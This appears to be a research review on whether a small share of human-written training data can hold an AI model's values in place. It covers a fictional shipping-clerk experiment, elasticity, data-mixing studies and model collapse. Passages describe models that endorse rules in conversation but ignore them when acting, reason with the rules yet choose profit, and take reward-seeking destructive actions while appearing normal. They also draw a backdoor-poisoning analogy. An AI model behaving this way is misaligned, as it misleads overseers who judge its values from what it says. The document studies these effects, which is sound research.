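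## Overriding earlier value training with two per cent of fine-tuning examples

Baines and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a small amount of later training data can undo the effect of much more earlier data. In September 2026 they reported midtraining a large model on 190 million tokens of documents about AI clerks who follow a rulebook. After fine-tuning, the model obeyed the rulebook in 90% of test cases where the rules conflicted with profit. When they changed 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) to favour profit, the model obeyed the rulebook in 13% of those cases.

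### The shipping task

The team invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can choose a crew by applying a rulebook called the Charter, which has no rules about cost. A crew qualifies if its skill at least matches the voyage's difficulty, it has made fewer than three voyages that week, and it has any specialty the voyage requires. The job goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three more rules settle ties. Alternatively, the clerk can maximise profit, an approach the team call Coin. The client's payment is fixed, so this means hiring the cheapest crew.

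In one training example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. All five crews have the required specialty and have made fewer than three voyages that week.

| Crew | Skill | Fixed charges | Daily rate per sailor | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 105 | 20 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 285 | 15 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 345 | 30 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 290 | 35 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 215 | 45 | 890 |

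The example is ambiguous because Kest is the only crew with enough skill and also the cheapest, so the answer "Kest" fits both the Charter and Coin. If Kest's fixed charges rose by 360, its price would be 765. The Charter would still require Kest, but the answer under Coin would be Uvara. In the team's tests, the Charter's choice also cost more, averaging about 1.5 times the price of the cheapest crew.

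For each motivation, language models wrote about 47,000 documents, such as memos, incident reports and blog posts. Each set had 47.5 million tokens, and the main model, GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters), trained on its set four times, for a total of 190 million. The team mixed in an equal amount of general text and gave a control model only general text. They then put every model through 100 million tokens of ordinary instruction training and fine-tuned it with two passes through the 8,192 shipping examples.

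### What 164 examples changed

The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air made each choice when the two motivations conflicted. In the remaining cases it chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

| Midtraining | Fine-tuning examples | Charter choice | Coin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | All ambiguous | 90% | 7% |
| Charter documents | 2% favour Coin | 13% | 82% |
| Coin documents | All ambiguous | 5% | 92% |
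| Coin documents | 2% favour Charter | 38% | 46% |
| General text only | All ambiguous | 37% | 55% |
| General text only | 2% favour Coin | 5% | 92% |
| General text only | 2% favour Charter | 77% | 9% |

When the fine-tuning examples were all ambiguous, each model followed the motivation in its documents. A few conflicting examples then changed its behaviour sharply. Baines and colleagues write that the preference reversed in both directions, but the model trained on Coin documents still chose Coin slightly more often than the Charter.

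The two directions look even less alike when compared with the control. Charter documents raised the rate of Charter choices by 53 points over the control when all the examples were ambiguous, but by only 8 points when 2% favoured Coin. Coin documents raised the rate of Coin choices by 37 points over the control both with and without conflicting examples. Those examples halved the rate, lowering it by 46 points, but they lowered the control's rate by the same amount. This was the only case the team found in which the documents' effect survived conflicting examples. It comes from a single training run, and Coin documents left no comparable advantage in the smaller models.

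The 164 examples contained very little text, though the team gives their total length as 45,000 tokens in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in an appendix. Depending on the count, the midtraining documents had about 4,200, 2,400 or 1,100 times as many tokens. Each example had 300 to 1,200 tokens, so all 164 should total between 49,000 and 197,000, which makes the lowest count slightly too low.

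Even these ratios understate the imbalance, because fine-tuning trained the model only on the answer's tokens, about 2% of each example. The model learned from perhaps 1,000 to 4,000 conflicting tokens, each seen twice. Still, nearly half of the 512 weight updates, each using 32 examples, should have included at least one conflicting example.

### More midtraining barely helped

The team varied the amount of midtraining as well as the mix of fine-tuning examples. The percentages here are for Charter choices.

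| Model | Tokens of Charter documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 million | 18% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 43% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 million | 48% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | None | 37% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 20 million | 84% | 15% |
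| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89% | 17% |

While the examples were ambiguous, adding more documents helped a great deal, up to a point. Once 2% of the examples favoured Coin, fifty times as much midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate by only two points. The 20-million-token run also used slightly different settings. In a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, the documents had no effect, however many were used.

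Fine-tuning could also fully substitute for the documents. The three control models in the table had seen no Charter documents, but when every fine-tuning example favoured the Charter, they made the Charter choice 96% to 98% of the time. That test covered only rules that the examples had demonstrated.

### Why the later examples won

The other 98% of the examples did not favour the Charter over hiring the cheapest crew, because both gave the same answer. A clerk that always hires the cheapest crew answers all 8,192 examples correctly, while a clerk that follows the Charter gets 164 wrong. Only these 164 examples, 2% of the fine-tuning data, separated the two motivations. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned documents are likewise the only training data that separate the backdoored behaviour from normal behaviour.

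The examples that favour Coin probably also dominated the gradients, because a model that follows the Charter soon predicts the ambiguous answers well but gives a low probability to answers that favour Coin. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) similarly argues that the examples furthest from an aligned model's own predictions do the most to undo its safety alignment.

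The fine-tuning examples also looked like the test, with a list of crews and a one-line answer, whereas the midtraining documents were mostly about clerks' work in general. About half of the midtraining documents worked through a specific case. When the team replaced those with descriptions of the same rules, Gemma 3 12B's rate of Charter choices after ambiguous fine-tuning fell from 65% to 37%, compared with 22% for the control. Documents that resemble the task therefore seem to influence the model's choices much more.

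The conflicting examples came last, too, and a toy calculation shows how much that could matter. Let w be the model's preference, from +1 for the Charter to −1 for Coin, and suppose that each relevant update moves w 1% of the way towards the motivation it favours. Long midtraining on the Charter brings w close to +1, and more documents can't raise it further. After n updates that favour Coin,

w = −1 + 2 × 0.99ⁿ

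With n = 250, w is about −0.84. A model that started neutral, at w = 0, would end at about −0.92, so the earlier training has almost no effect on the result. If the Coin updates had instead been shuffled among the Charter updates, making up 2% of the total, w would have settled near +0.96.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Souly and colleagues saw in Llama, where a backdoor faded if all the poisoned examples came first and survived if they were spread throughout training. On this account, the share of human-written data matters most when it is mixed with competing data in the same stage of training, and a later stage without it can undo its effect. Baines and colleagues did not test the reverse order, with conflicting examples first and Charter documents last, so their results can't separate the effect of timing from those of format and content.

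### When most of the later examples support the value

When the team repeated an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues on documents about a model specification, they set a few conflicting examples against a majority that clearly showed the intended behaviour. None of the shipping experiments did this. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant reasons and acts in line with the specification. In some runs they replaced a fraction of the answers with opposite ones to the same prompts. They then measured how often the model took harmful actions as an agent, which the original model did 67% of the time.

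| Share of opposing examples | With specification documents | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

About 200 opposing examples still reversed much of the models' improvement over the original, but the model trained on the documents kept roughly three fifths of it, compared with less than a tenth for the model trained without them. With 20% opposing examples, the rate for the model trained on the documents was back at 67%. A newer model, Qwen3-32B, was more robust and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples opposed the specification.

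This result is more encouraging for human anchors than the shipping result, because earlier documents gave real protection when most of the later examples agreed with them. Li and colleagues had reported even greater robustness, but in their chart the model trained on the documents scores about 50% before any opposing examples are added. The model they released scores about 3% in the same condition, so behaviour had much less room to get worse in the chart.

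### Drift back towards pretraining

Small fine-tuning sets, even harmless ones, can weaken a model's safety training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because models are elastic, meaning that a dataset much smaller than the one used to align a model can return it to something close to its pretrained behaviour. This explanation gives early data more influence than the shipping experiments do.

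Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, because better prediction allows shorter codes. When new data disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, ΔKLᵢ is the change in the distance between the model's predictions and that dataset, and F is the same for every dataset. Olmo 3 7B was trained on about 6.1 trillion tokens before post-training and 45 billion during it. If the law held exactly, a disturbance would worsen the model's fit to the post-training data about 135 times as much as its fit to the earlier text.

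Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline then slowed, which the team attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. They found the same pattern when they trained models to continue film reviews positively and then negatively. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

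In a second experiment, the team saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forwards) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backwards). The loss was lower going backwards in all 27 comparisons, though in one case by only 0.0002. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and earlier copies may write more predictable text.

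The theory is limited here because it treats all the datasets as if the model compressed them together, so it does not account for the order of training. Ji and colleagues also say they have not systematically tested elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

A pull towards pretraining can't fully explain the shipping results either. The control made Charter choices 37% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning, which roughly indicates where GLM-4.5-Air would settle without Charter documents. With 2% Coin examples, the Charter-trained model fell to 13%, well below that level and close to what the new examples favoured. The later examples therefore taught the model a different preference as well as undoing the effect of its midtraining.

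Earlier fine-tuning can also leave a trace after behaviour has returned to its starting point. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models on positive film reviews and then reversed the training until their behaviour scored the same as before. In one set of runs, a model that had first trained on the positive reviews for 1,024 steps gave the original reviews about 13% more probability per token than a model that had skipped that stage (average log-probabilities of −2.874 and −3.000). Models with more of the earlier training also relearned the behaviour faster. Value training that later data has overridden may therefore still make a model easier to repair, which fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that a few hundred good answers largely restored a misaligned model.

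If elasticity is real, a model would tend to return to whatever dominated its pretraining, so a small human-written fine-tuning set would do little on its own to hold values in place. Its effect would last longer if most of the pretraining text supported the same values, but a corpus written mostly by AI might not support them.

### Endorsing the Charter and ignoring it

On the shipping task, one Charter-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air made the Charter choice 90% of the time and the other 13%, but the two were almost indistinguishable in conversation. Baines and colleagues gave both a multiple-choice quiz with 14 questions on each of seven rules, asked them to explain how they would pick a crew, and gave them everyday dilemmas, such as whether to give an order to a cheaper supplier when it is another supplier's turn under a fairness policy. The 13% version did as well on the quiz as the 90%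 version, and its answers favoured rules over profit about as often.

As the team raised the cost of the Charter's crew relative to the cheapest one, the altered model chose it much less often, while the version with only ambiguous examples hardly changed its choices. In tests on Gemma 3 27B, telling a model to follow the Charter by name made no significant difference, and only supplying the full rules did.

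This gap could mean that the model's stated values have little to do with how it acts. It could also mean that the 164 examples created a narrow exception, so that the model chooses profit when given a list of crews and prices but would still put rules first elsewhere. The conversational tests can't show which explanation is right, because they record only the model's answers about what it would do. Either way, a developer who asked the model about its values to check whether a small share of human data had held them in place would have missed the change. The team compare this with work by Richard Qi and colleagues, whose model took destructive actions to earn reward but seemed normal in conversation.

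### Rules that the examples never show

Developers want midtraining to cover situations that their fine-tuning examples leave out. To test whether it does, the team fine-tuned models on examples that all favoured the Charter. Only five of the Charter's seven rules ever decided the outcome in these examples, but the midtraining documents covered all seven. On cases that turned on one of the other two rules, Charter documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gain shrank when the team removed worked examples of the two rules from the documents.

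In a second setting, the team invented a programming language, Python 4, with eight unusual rules. One requires two semicolons at the end of every line, and another puts logical operators in capital letters. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of the rules and left out the other four. After about 1,000 examples, GLM-4.5-Air's use of the omitted rules had fallen from 75% to 50%. In two smaller Gemma 4 models, it fell from 60% to 24% and from 48% to 9%. The fine-tuning weakened what the documents had taught, although none of its examples were meant to oppose it.

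The team also repeated a simpler experiment by Li and colleagues on six models. Documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to pride in America, and fine-tuning then taught the model to like cream cheese. If the documents affect how a model interprets the fine-tuning, the two together should have more effect than the sum of each alone:

interaction = (both − fine-tuning only) − (documents only − neither)

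where each term is the strength of the wider value after that training. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The estimates ranged from −0.04 to 0.20. Documents can guide how a model generalises, but at this scale they do so unreliably.

### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases

The team also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, again using only ambiguous cases. With supervised fine-tuning, the Charter-trained version made the Charter choice 40% of the time and the control 20%. The team reports a gain of 34%, which does not match these figures. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both versions usually chose Coin. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens a model's existing tendencies,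 and both versions leaned towards Coin beforehand.

Letting the model reason before answering gave the Charter-trained version a moderate advantage, but the advantage shrank slightly after 256 steps of reinforcement learning. In its reasoning, the model often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases from the midtraining documents, and then chose the most profitable one anyway. The team could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

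The same Gemma 4 model is also an exception to the main result. When 2% of its supervised examples favoured Coin, its rate of Charter choices fell from 40% to 29%, a much smaller drop than in GLM-4.5-Air.

### An invented rulebook and unknown laboratory methods

Baines and colleagues acknowledge that the shipping task is simple and leaves out much of what makes real alignment difficult. They trained most versions only once and used few model families. They made the world fictional so that associations from pretraining would not decide the result. This makes the experiment cleaner but less like a test of honesty or kindness, which have far more support in ordinary pretraining text than a rule about crew deferrals.

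The instruction training was also light, with about 0.2% as many tokens as Olmo 3 7B's post-training, and there was no preference training. The team built their method from published work and expect leading AI companies to have more effective, undisclosed ones. For instance, the benefit of Anthropic's constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded similar behaviour. It would be harder for a developer to guarantee that later training supports the earlier values if other models wrote most of a large post-training set, because a few hundred examples that favour a different motivation could easily go unnoticed.

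## A small human share in mostly AI-written training data

Other models now write more than half of the text in some stages of training, so a small human share is no longer hypothetical. The published figures are incomplete and vary widely between stages.

### How much training data is AI-written

Some of the clearest figures come from Olmo 3's midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues list every source in the 100-billion-token mixture and label the synthetic ones, which make up about 57.5%. These include mathematics problems, Python code, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning. The rest is selected web pages (27.5%), code from public repositories (10%) and PDFs (5%). A year earlier, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the predecessor's pretraining used mostly web data, but much of the specialised data in its midtraining was already synthetic.

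The AI-written share of pretraining data is harder to establish. Five reports from 2026 give partial information: NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, *Motif 3*, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*.

| Model | Stage and size | Published information |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Midtraining, 100 billion tokens | About 57.5% AI-written |
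| Trinity Large | Pretraining, mixture of 20 trillion tokens | Over 8 trillion AI-written tokens, or about 40% if each went in once |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Pretraining, 15 trillion tokens and then 5 trillion | Filtered and AI-written web text together made up 49%, then 38% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Continued pretraining, 100 billion tokens | 10% text in Indian languages, with AI-written and natural text counted together |
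| Motif 3 | Pretraining, 12.5 trillion tokens | About 70% from NVIDIA's public collection, which is partly AI-written |
| Beam | Pretraining, 23.8 trillion tokens | Shares by subject, such as web text and code, with no separate line for AI-written text |

Much of the AI-written text is rephrased web text. For Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI selected good web documents and had models rephrase them, for example as questions and answers or in the tone of a teacher. This produced about 6.5 trillion of the 8 trillion tokens. AI-written text can therefore still contain ideas from its source. Most of the slanted claims in Graf and colleagues' experiment survived such rewriting, so some of the values people expressed in the originals may survive it too.

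Some of the new text directly concerns values. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA built multiple-choice questions about moral situations from two research collections and had a Qwen model write out the reasoning behind the answers. NVIDIA published the data, and Motif's developers included that release in their own pretraining. One model's moral reasoning can therefore end up in the training data of several companies' models.

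In post-training the AI-written share can be higher still, as it was for Olmo 3 Think, where people contributed mainly prompts.

### Replacing human examples in fact checking and question answering

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, tested how much human-written training data a model can do without. They used eight datasets, four for fact checking and four for question answering, in which each example is a claim or question about a passage of text. They had GPT-3.5 write a replacement for every example, using the same passages. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on training sets of constant size, replacing more of the human data each time.

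On almost all the datasets, performance fell only slightly until 90% of the examples were AI-written, then dropped sharply when the last 10% of human examples were replaced too. To examine that last 10% more closely, the researchers compared training sets of 5,000 examples that included 125 human examples (2.5%) with sets of the same size that included none. The table shows the question-answering results as BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. The last two columns are averages over three runs.

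| Dataset | All human | 90% AI-written | All AI-written | 125 human examples in 5,000 | No human examples in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations) | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| FairyTaleQA (children's stories) | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| QAConv (emails and discussions) | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new case) | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 | 69.5 | 59.6 |

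The 125 human examples raised the score in all twelve pairs of runs, though by only about two points on average for QAConv. Human examples also reliably raised scores for fact checking. One of the fact-checking datasets, SciFact, was so small that its training set had only 500 examples, about a dozen of them (2.5%) human. With training sets of 1,000 examples, the results were noisier, and in a minority of cases the human examples didn't raise the score.

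Ashok and May also estimated how many AI-written examples it would take to match 200 human ones. They trained models on AI-written sets of different sizes and fitted a curve,

score = b₀ + b₁ ln n

where n is the number of examples and b₀ and b₁ are constants for the dataset. They then added 200 human examples to each set and read off the curve how large a purely AI-written set would have to be for the same score. They did this for four datasets.

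| Dataset | Extra AI-written examples needed (median) | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 15,129 to 813,135 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 9,711 to 22,931 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 3,623 to 21,944 |
| FEVER | 237 | −1,400 to 7,073 |

The largest numbers should be treated with caution because the curve is logarithmic. If ten times as much AI-written data raises the score by two points, a four-point gain from human examples counts as a hundredfold increase in AI-written data. When the curve is nearly flat, even a modest gain equates to an enormous amount of AI-written data. Ashok and May read the FairyTaleQA figure as a sign that human data may sometimes raise performance to a level that no amount of AI-written data can reach, and not as a literal estimate.

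Human examples had only a weak advantage on FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia. The median human example was worth little more than one AI-written example, and at least a quarter of the estimates were negative, because accuracy had nearly stopped rising and extra data of either kind made little difference. Accuracy still levelled off sooner with human examples. Adding 200 of them to 3,000 AI-written examples brought accuracy to 89.25%, and it took at least 2,000 additional AI-written examples to get the same result without them.

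It is less clear what the model learned from the human examples. On most of the fact-checking datasets, GPT-3.5 repeated itself less than people did, so a lack of variety in the AI-written data doesn't explain the gap. But its questions and answers were longer than theirs, and it copied more wording from the passages. A few human examples may have been enough to teach the model the habits of the people who wrote the test, such as how short an answer should be. That would be similar to LIMA's result, where about a thousand examples set the style of a model's answers.

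A further experiment supports this reading. When the researchers trained on some fact-checking datasets and tested on another, human data still helped, but performance fell steadily as they replaced more of it, so a small human share no longer had an outsized effect. In one test, accuracy was 70.0% with human data only, 67.6% with a quarter of it replaced and 65.9% with half replaced. This seriously limits human anchors, because values have to hold in situations the human examples don't cover.

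Even the purely AI-written sets relied on people. Each time GPT-3.5 wrote an example, its prompt included three human-written ones drawn at random from the original data. The researchers also told it whether to write a true or a false claim. Without that instruction, about 90% of its claims were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the original datasets. A developer would have needed to know the right proportion to correct this.

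None of the eight tasks measured values, but Ashok and May mention two findings that suggest a greater need for people when the data concerns values. Zhuoyan Li and colleagues found that AI-written data was less useful for classifying text when the task was more subjective, and Felkner and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often disagreed with people on important ethical questions.

### The same budget spent on human or AI-written data

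Two years later, a study of preference training seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested whether human or AI-written data improves a model more for the same money. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on preferred answers, then gave them preference training on pairs of answers. In the human data, people chose the better answer. In the AI-written data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations and both answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model picked the better one by a majority of 32 votes.

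The team estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, while an AI-written one costs about 1 cent for general helpfulness or 2 cents for summarising. A budget of $1,000 therefore bought 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI-written ones on helpfulness. Each model answered 2,048 test prompts, and a separate AI judge compared its answers with reference answers. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the model's answer.

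AI-written data did as well as human data or better at every budget where both were tested, from $100 to $1,000. But adding more of it soon stopped helping. Most of the gain came within the first few hundred dollars, and Olmo 3 7B's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. HelpSteer3, the best human dataset for helpfulness, did little at these budgets but kept improving results at larger ones. With 10,000 comparisons, which cost $13,000, it overtook the best AI-written result for two of the three models. Human data never overtook AI-written data on summarising.

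Much of the disagreement with Ashok and May comes from what each team held constant. Ashok and May compared equal numbers of examples, while Banerjee and colleagues compared equal costs. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices for helpfulness, 200 human examples cost as much as about 25,500 AI-written ones. By Ashok and May's median estimates, that money would be better spent on AI-written data for ROPES and WANLI but on human data for FairyTaleQA. The comparison is rough because the prices come from a different kind of task, but it shows that a human example can be worth dozens of AI-written ones and still be the worse purchase. Both studies also give some reason to think that AI-written data reaches a limit that human data can pass.

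The tests also measure different things. In question answering, a model scores well by matching the answer a person wrote. In the preference study, it scores well when an AI judge prefers its answer to the reference answer, so a model that imitated the references perfectly would win only about half the time. The judge predicted human opinion reasonably well. It agreed with two of the researchers on 72% and 76% of a sample of helpfulness comparisons, and those two agreed with each other on 80%. But a preference for one answer over another is weak evidence about honesty or restraint, as it was in the LIMA experiments.

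Holding cost constant may be the wrong way to assess a human anchor. A thousand human comparisons at $1.30 each would be a tiny part of the cost of training a large model, so a developer can afford to add them to any amount of AI-written data. The more important question is whether so few comparisons would have any useful effect in the mix.

Some of the results from training on human data alone are discouraging. Qwen2.5-7B won 41% of the summarising comparisons before any training, but only 20% after training on 230 human comparisons. It needed about 6,000 to return to its starting level. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small fine-tuning set can damage an existing ability before there is enough data to improve it. The source of the human data mattered too. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit comment scores left every model less helpful than before, perhaps because people also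 upvote comments for being funny or early. HelpSteer3, by contrast, came from people who compared assistants' answers under written guidelines.

### Human judgments mixed with AI feedback

Banerjee and colleagues also divided a $13,000 budget between the two kinds of data, spending 95% to 99% on human comparisons. Human comparisons cost much more than AI-written ones, so a large part of the data was still AI-written. Dividing each amount by the price per comparison gives the following shares.

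| Task | Human share of examples when 95% of the money is for human data | Human share when 99% is |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 13% | 44% |
| Summarising | 22% | 60% |

On average, no mixture clearly beat the better of the two sources used alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on summarising, every mixture won between 52% and 56% of comparisons, below both the best AI-written result (72%) and the best human one (59%). Those mixtures contained $130 to $650 of AI-written data, which would have produced most of the possible gain on its own. The human comparisons in the mixtures seem to have pulled the model away from the kind of output the AI judge picked.

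This result is weaker evidence against human anchors than it seems, because the human data clearly influenced the model, as an anchor must. That influence lowered the score because the judge, another language model, preferred the summaries the AI-written data taught. It might have counted as an improvement if people had scored the answers, or if the test had measured a value that the AI-written data lacked. The experiment can't show whether it would have, and it didn't include human shares as small as the 2.5% in Ashok and May's tests. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of targeted human data would do more than a mixture based on cost.

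Other teams have divided the work by subject. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes how Bai and colleagues trained a reward model in 2022 on human judgments of which answer was more helpful and AI judgments of which was less harmful. People therefore supplied no labels for harmlessness, the part of the task closest to values. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), recommends almost the reverse, with AI feedback better suited to well-defined tasks with objective measures and human feedback better for values and for questions that depend on subtle context. It adds that developers can combine the two, but gives no proportion.

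A third arrangement uses human judgments to train the AI judge. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, found that language models asked to compare answers without special training did 9% to 36% worse than conventional reward models on tasks similar to the reward models' training data. They then trained a model on its own written reasoning, so that its verdicts came to match human ones. With a judge trained this way, people could supply a very small share of the final labels and leave the rest to the judge, but any mistake it learned would spread through the labels it produced.

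None of these studies measured the smallest human share that would be enough for helpfulness or for values. The lowest human share mixed with AI feedback was 13%, in Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness runs, and that mixture did no better than the better of the two sources alone.

### Models trained on each other's text

If each model writes training data for the next, a small error can grow with each generation. Most research on this concerns model collapse, in which the text loses variety or quality over several generations.

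A simple case shows how. Suppose a word appears once in a text of 10,000 words. A model that has learned the frequency of every word exactly then writes a new text of the same length, choosing words at random in those proportions. The chance that the rare word never appears is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

If a word has disappeared from the AI-written text, the next model can't relearn it from that text alone. Keeping human text in the training data can bring the word back, so the size of the human share matters.

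*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) studies this with n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of short word sequences. Rare words and phrases disappear first. In the paper's simplest mathematical model, the fraction of text that AI output replaces each round controls how fast the text changes but not where it ends up.

Experiments with language models have given similar results. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) reports training models from scratch over many generations. Output quality improved at first, but variety declined, in extreme cases within ten generations. Adding fresh human data in each generation slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

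Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, retrained eight existing open models over five generations. In each generation, every model started from its original weights and trained on a shared pool of text the models had written. The models drifted together towards a style with fewer function words, such as "the" and "of". When human text made up a quarter or a half of the pool, the models drifted more slowly but in the same direction.

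The same experiment had one model, Phi-2, write most of the pool, because the researchers thought it might pull the others towards its own style. Even when Phi-2 wrote 90% of the text, it mainly delayed the other models' drift, by about two and a half generations. This is mildly reassuring about models trained mostly on one supplier's output. However, a style is easier to measure than a value, and the models started each generation from their original weights, which may have limited how far they could drift.

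Theoretical results give more reason for optimism about a small human share. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) proves that, for models that learn from examples in their prompt, repeated training converges if a constant proportion of the data is human. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) treats repeated training as a random process and finds that the models stay within a limited distance of a stable point once the ratio of human to AI-written data passes a threshold. This distance is between probability distributions over outputs, so a model could stay close to the stable point and still change in a rare but important behaviour.

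There is also a dispute about whether the human share has to stay constant. If each generation's text replaces the last, the share of human text drops to zero after one round. If developers keep the old data and add to it, the share shrinks more slowly. When each round adds as much AI-written text as there was human text at the start, it is

human share after n rounds = 1 / (n + 1)

or 10% after nine rounds. *Position* (2025) argues that a fixed human share is sufficient to avoid collapse but not necessary, and that some readers have mistaken one for the other. It also quotes the opposite view from Dohmatob and colleagues, who hold that developers can't generally avoid collapse by simple adjustments unless they eventually remove nearly all of the AI-written data.

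| Work | Human share | What it measured | Effect of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | 25% or 50% | Writing style | Slower drift in the same direction |
| *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* | Several proportions | Quality and variety of text | Slower loss of variety |
| *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* | Several proportions, in theory | Vocabulary | Changes the speed, not the end point |
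| *A Theoretical Perspective* | Any constant proportion, in theory | Convergence of training | Training converges |
| *Preventing Model Collapse* | Above a threshold, in theory | Distance between output distributions | Distance stays limited |

All five concern the text or its statistics, and none measured values. A retained human share of a quarter or a half is also far more than a developer could supply by hand. Preserving values might take less human text, since a single disposition is simpler than the whole vocabulary of a language. It might instead take more, because nothing competes with a rare word, whereas AI-written text may express a competing value throughout.

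### A simple picture of pull and drift

In most of the experiments, human data slowed the drift, while some of the theory predicts that human data stops it. An example with invented numbers shows why slowing and stopping can be hard to tell apart.

Let x be how far a model's behaviour has moved from what people intended, for example the gap between how often it deceives users and how often its developers meant it to. In each round, human data removes a fraction a of this deviation, and AI-written data adds a fixed amount d:

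new x = x − ax + d

The deviation stops changing when the amount removed equals the amount added, so that ax = d. It therefore settles at

x = d / a

With d = 0.1, this is 0.2 when a = 0.5 and 5 when a = 0.02. The table shows how the deviation changes, starting from zero.

| Pull of the human data (a) | After 5 rounds | After 50 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 1 |
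| 0.02 | 0.48 | 3.18 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | Never |

After five rounds, a weak pull from the human data looks almost the same as none. A five-round experiment such as Liu and Han's could show that human data slows the drift, but not whether the drift would eventually stop, or where. A developer might need dozens of rounds to tell a drift that settles from one that grows without limit.

The number a measures pull, not the human share of the data. A 2% share might produce a pull of 0.5 or almost none. The small set of good answers that repaired Wang and colleagues' misaligned model had a very strong pull, whereas the Charter documents in the shipping experiments had almost none once a small share of later examples favoured profit. The pull depends on what the data shows, when the model learns from it and what the other data shows about the same situations.

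A developer could estimate a and d by running one round of training from two starting points. Suppose a model with a deviation of 0.2 ends the round at 0.26, and a model with a deviation of 1.0 ends it at 0.90. The gap between them shrank by a fifth, from 0.8 to 0.64, so a = 0.2. Without drift, the first model would have fallen from 0.2 to 0.16. It ended 0.1 higher, so d = 0.1, and the deviation should settle at d/a = 0.5. No one has published such a measurement for values.

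This estimate assumes that AI-written data pushes in the same direction every round. If the pushes were the same size but random in direction, they would partly cancel, and with a = 0.02 the typical deviation would settle near 0.5 instead of 5. A consistent bias, such as a slight tendency to flatter, is much more dangerous than random errors of the same size. Such a bias is more likely when one model or a few closely related models write most of the data.

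It also assumes that a and d stay the same, and they may not. If each model chooses or grades the data for the next one, a model that has drifted may favour text that shares its bias, and d would then grow with x. Suppose the push is d + kx, where k is the strength of this feedback. If a is greater than k, the deviation settles at d / (a − k). With a and d both at 0.1 and k at 0.08, it settles at 5 instead of 1, and if k reaches 0.1 it never settles. A developer could not find d by reading the text, because AI-written data can carry traits that no reader would notice, so they would have to estimate it from the behaviour of models trained on that data.
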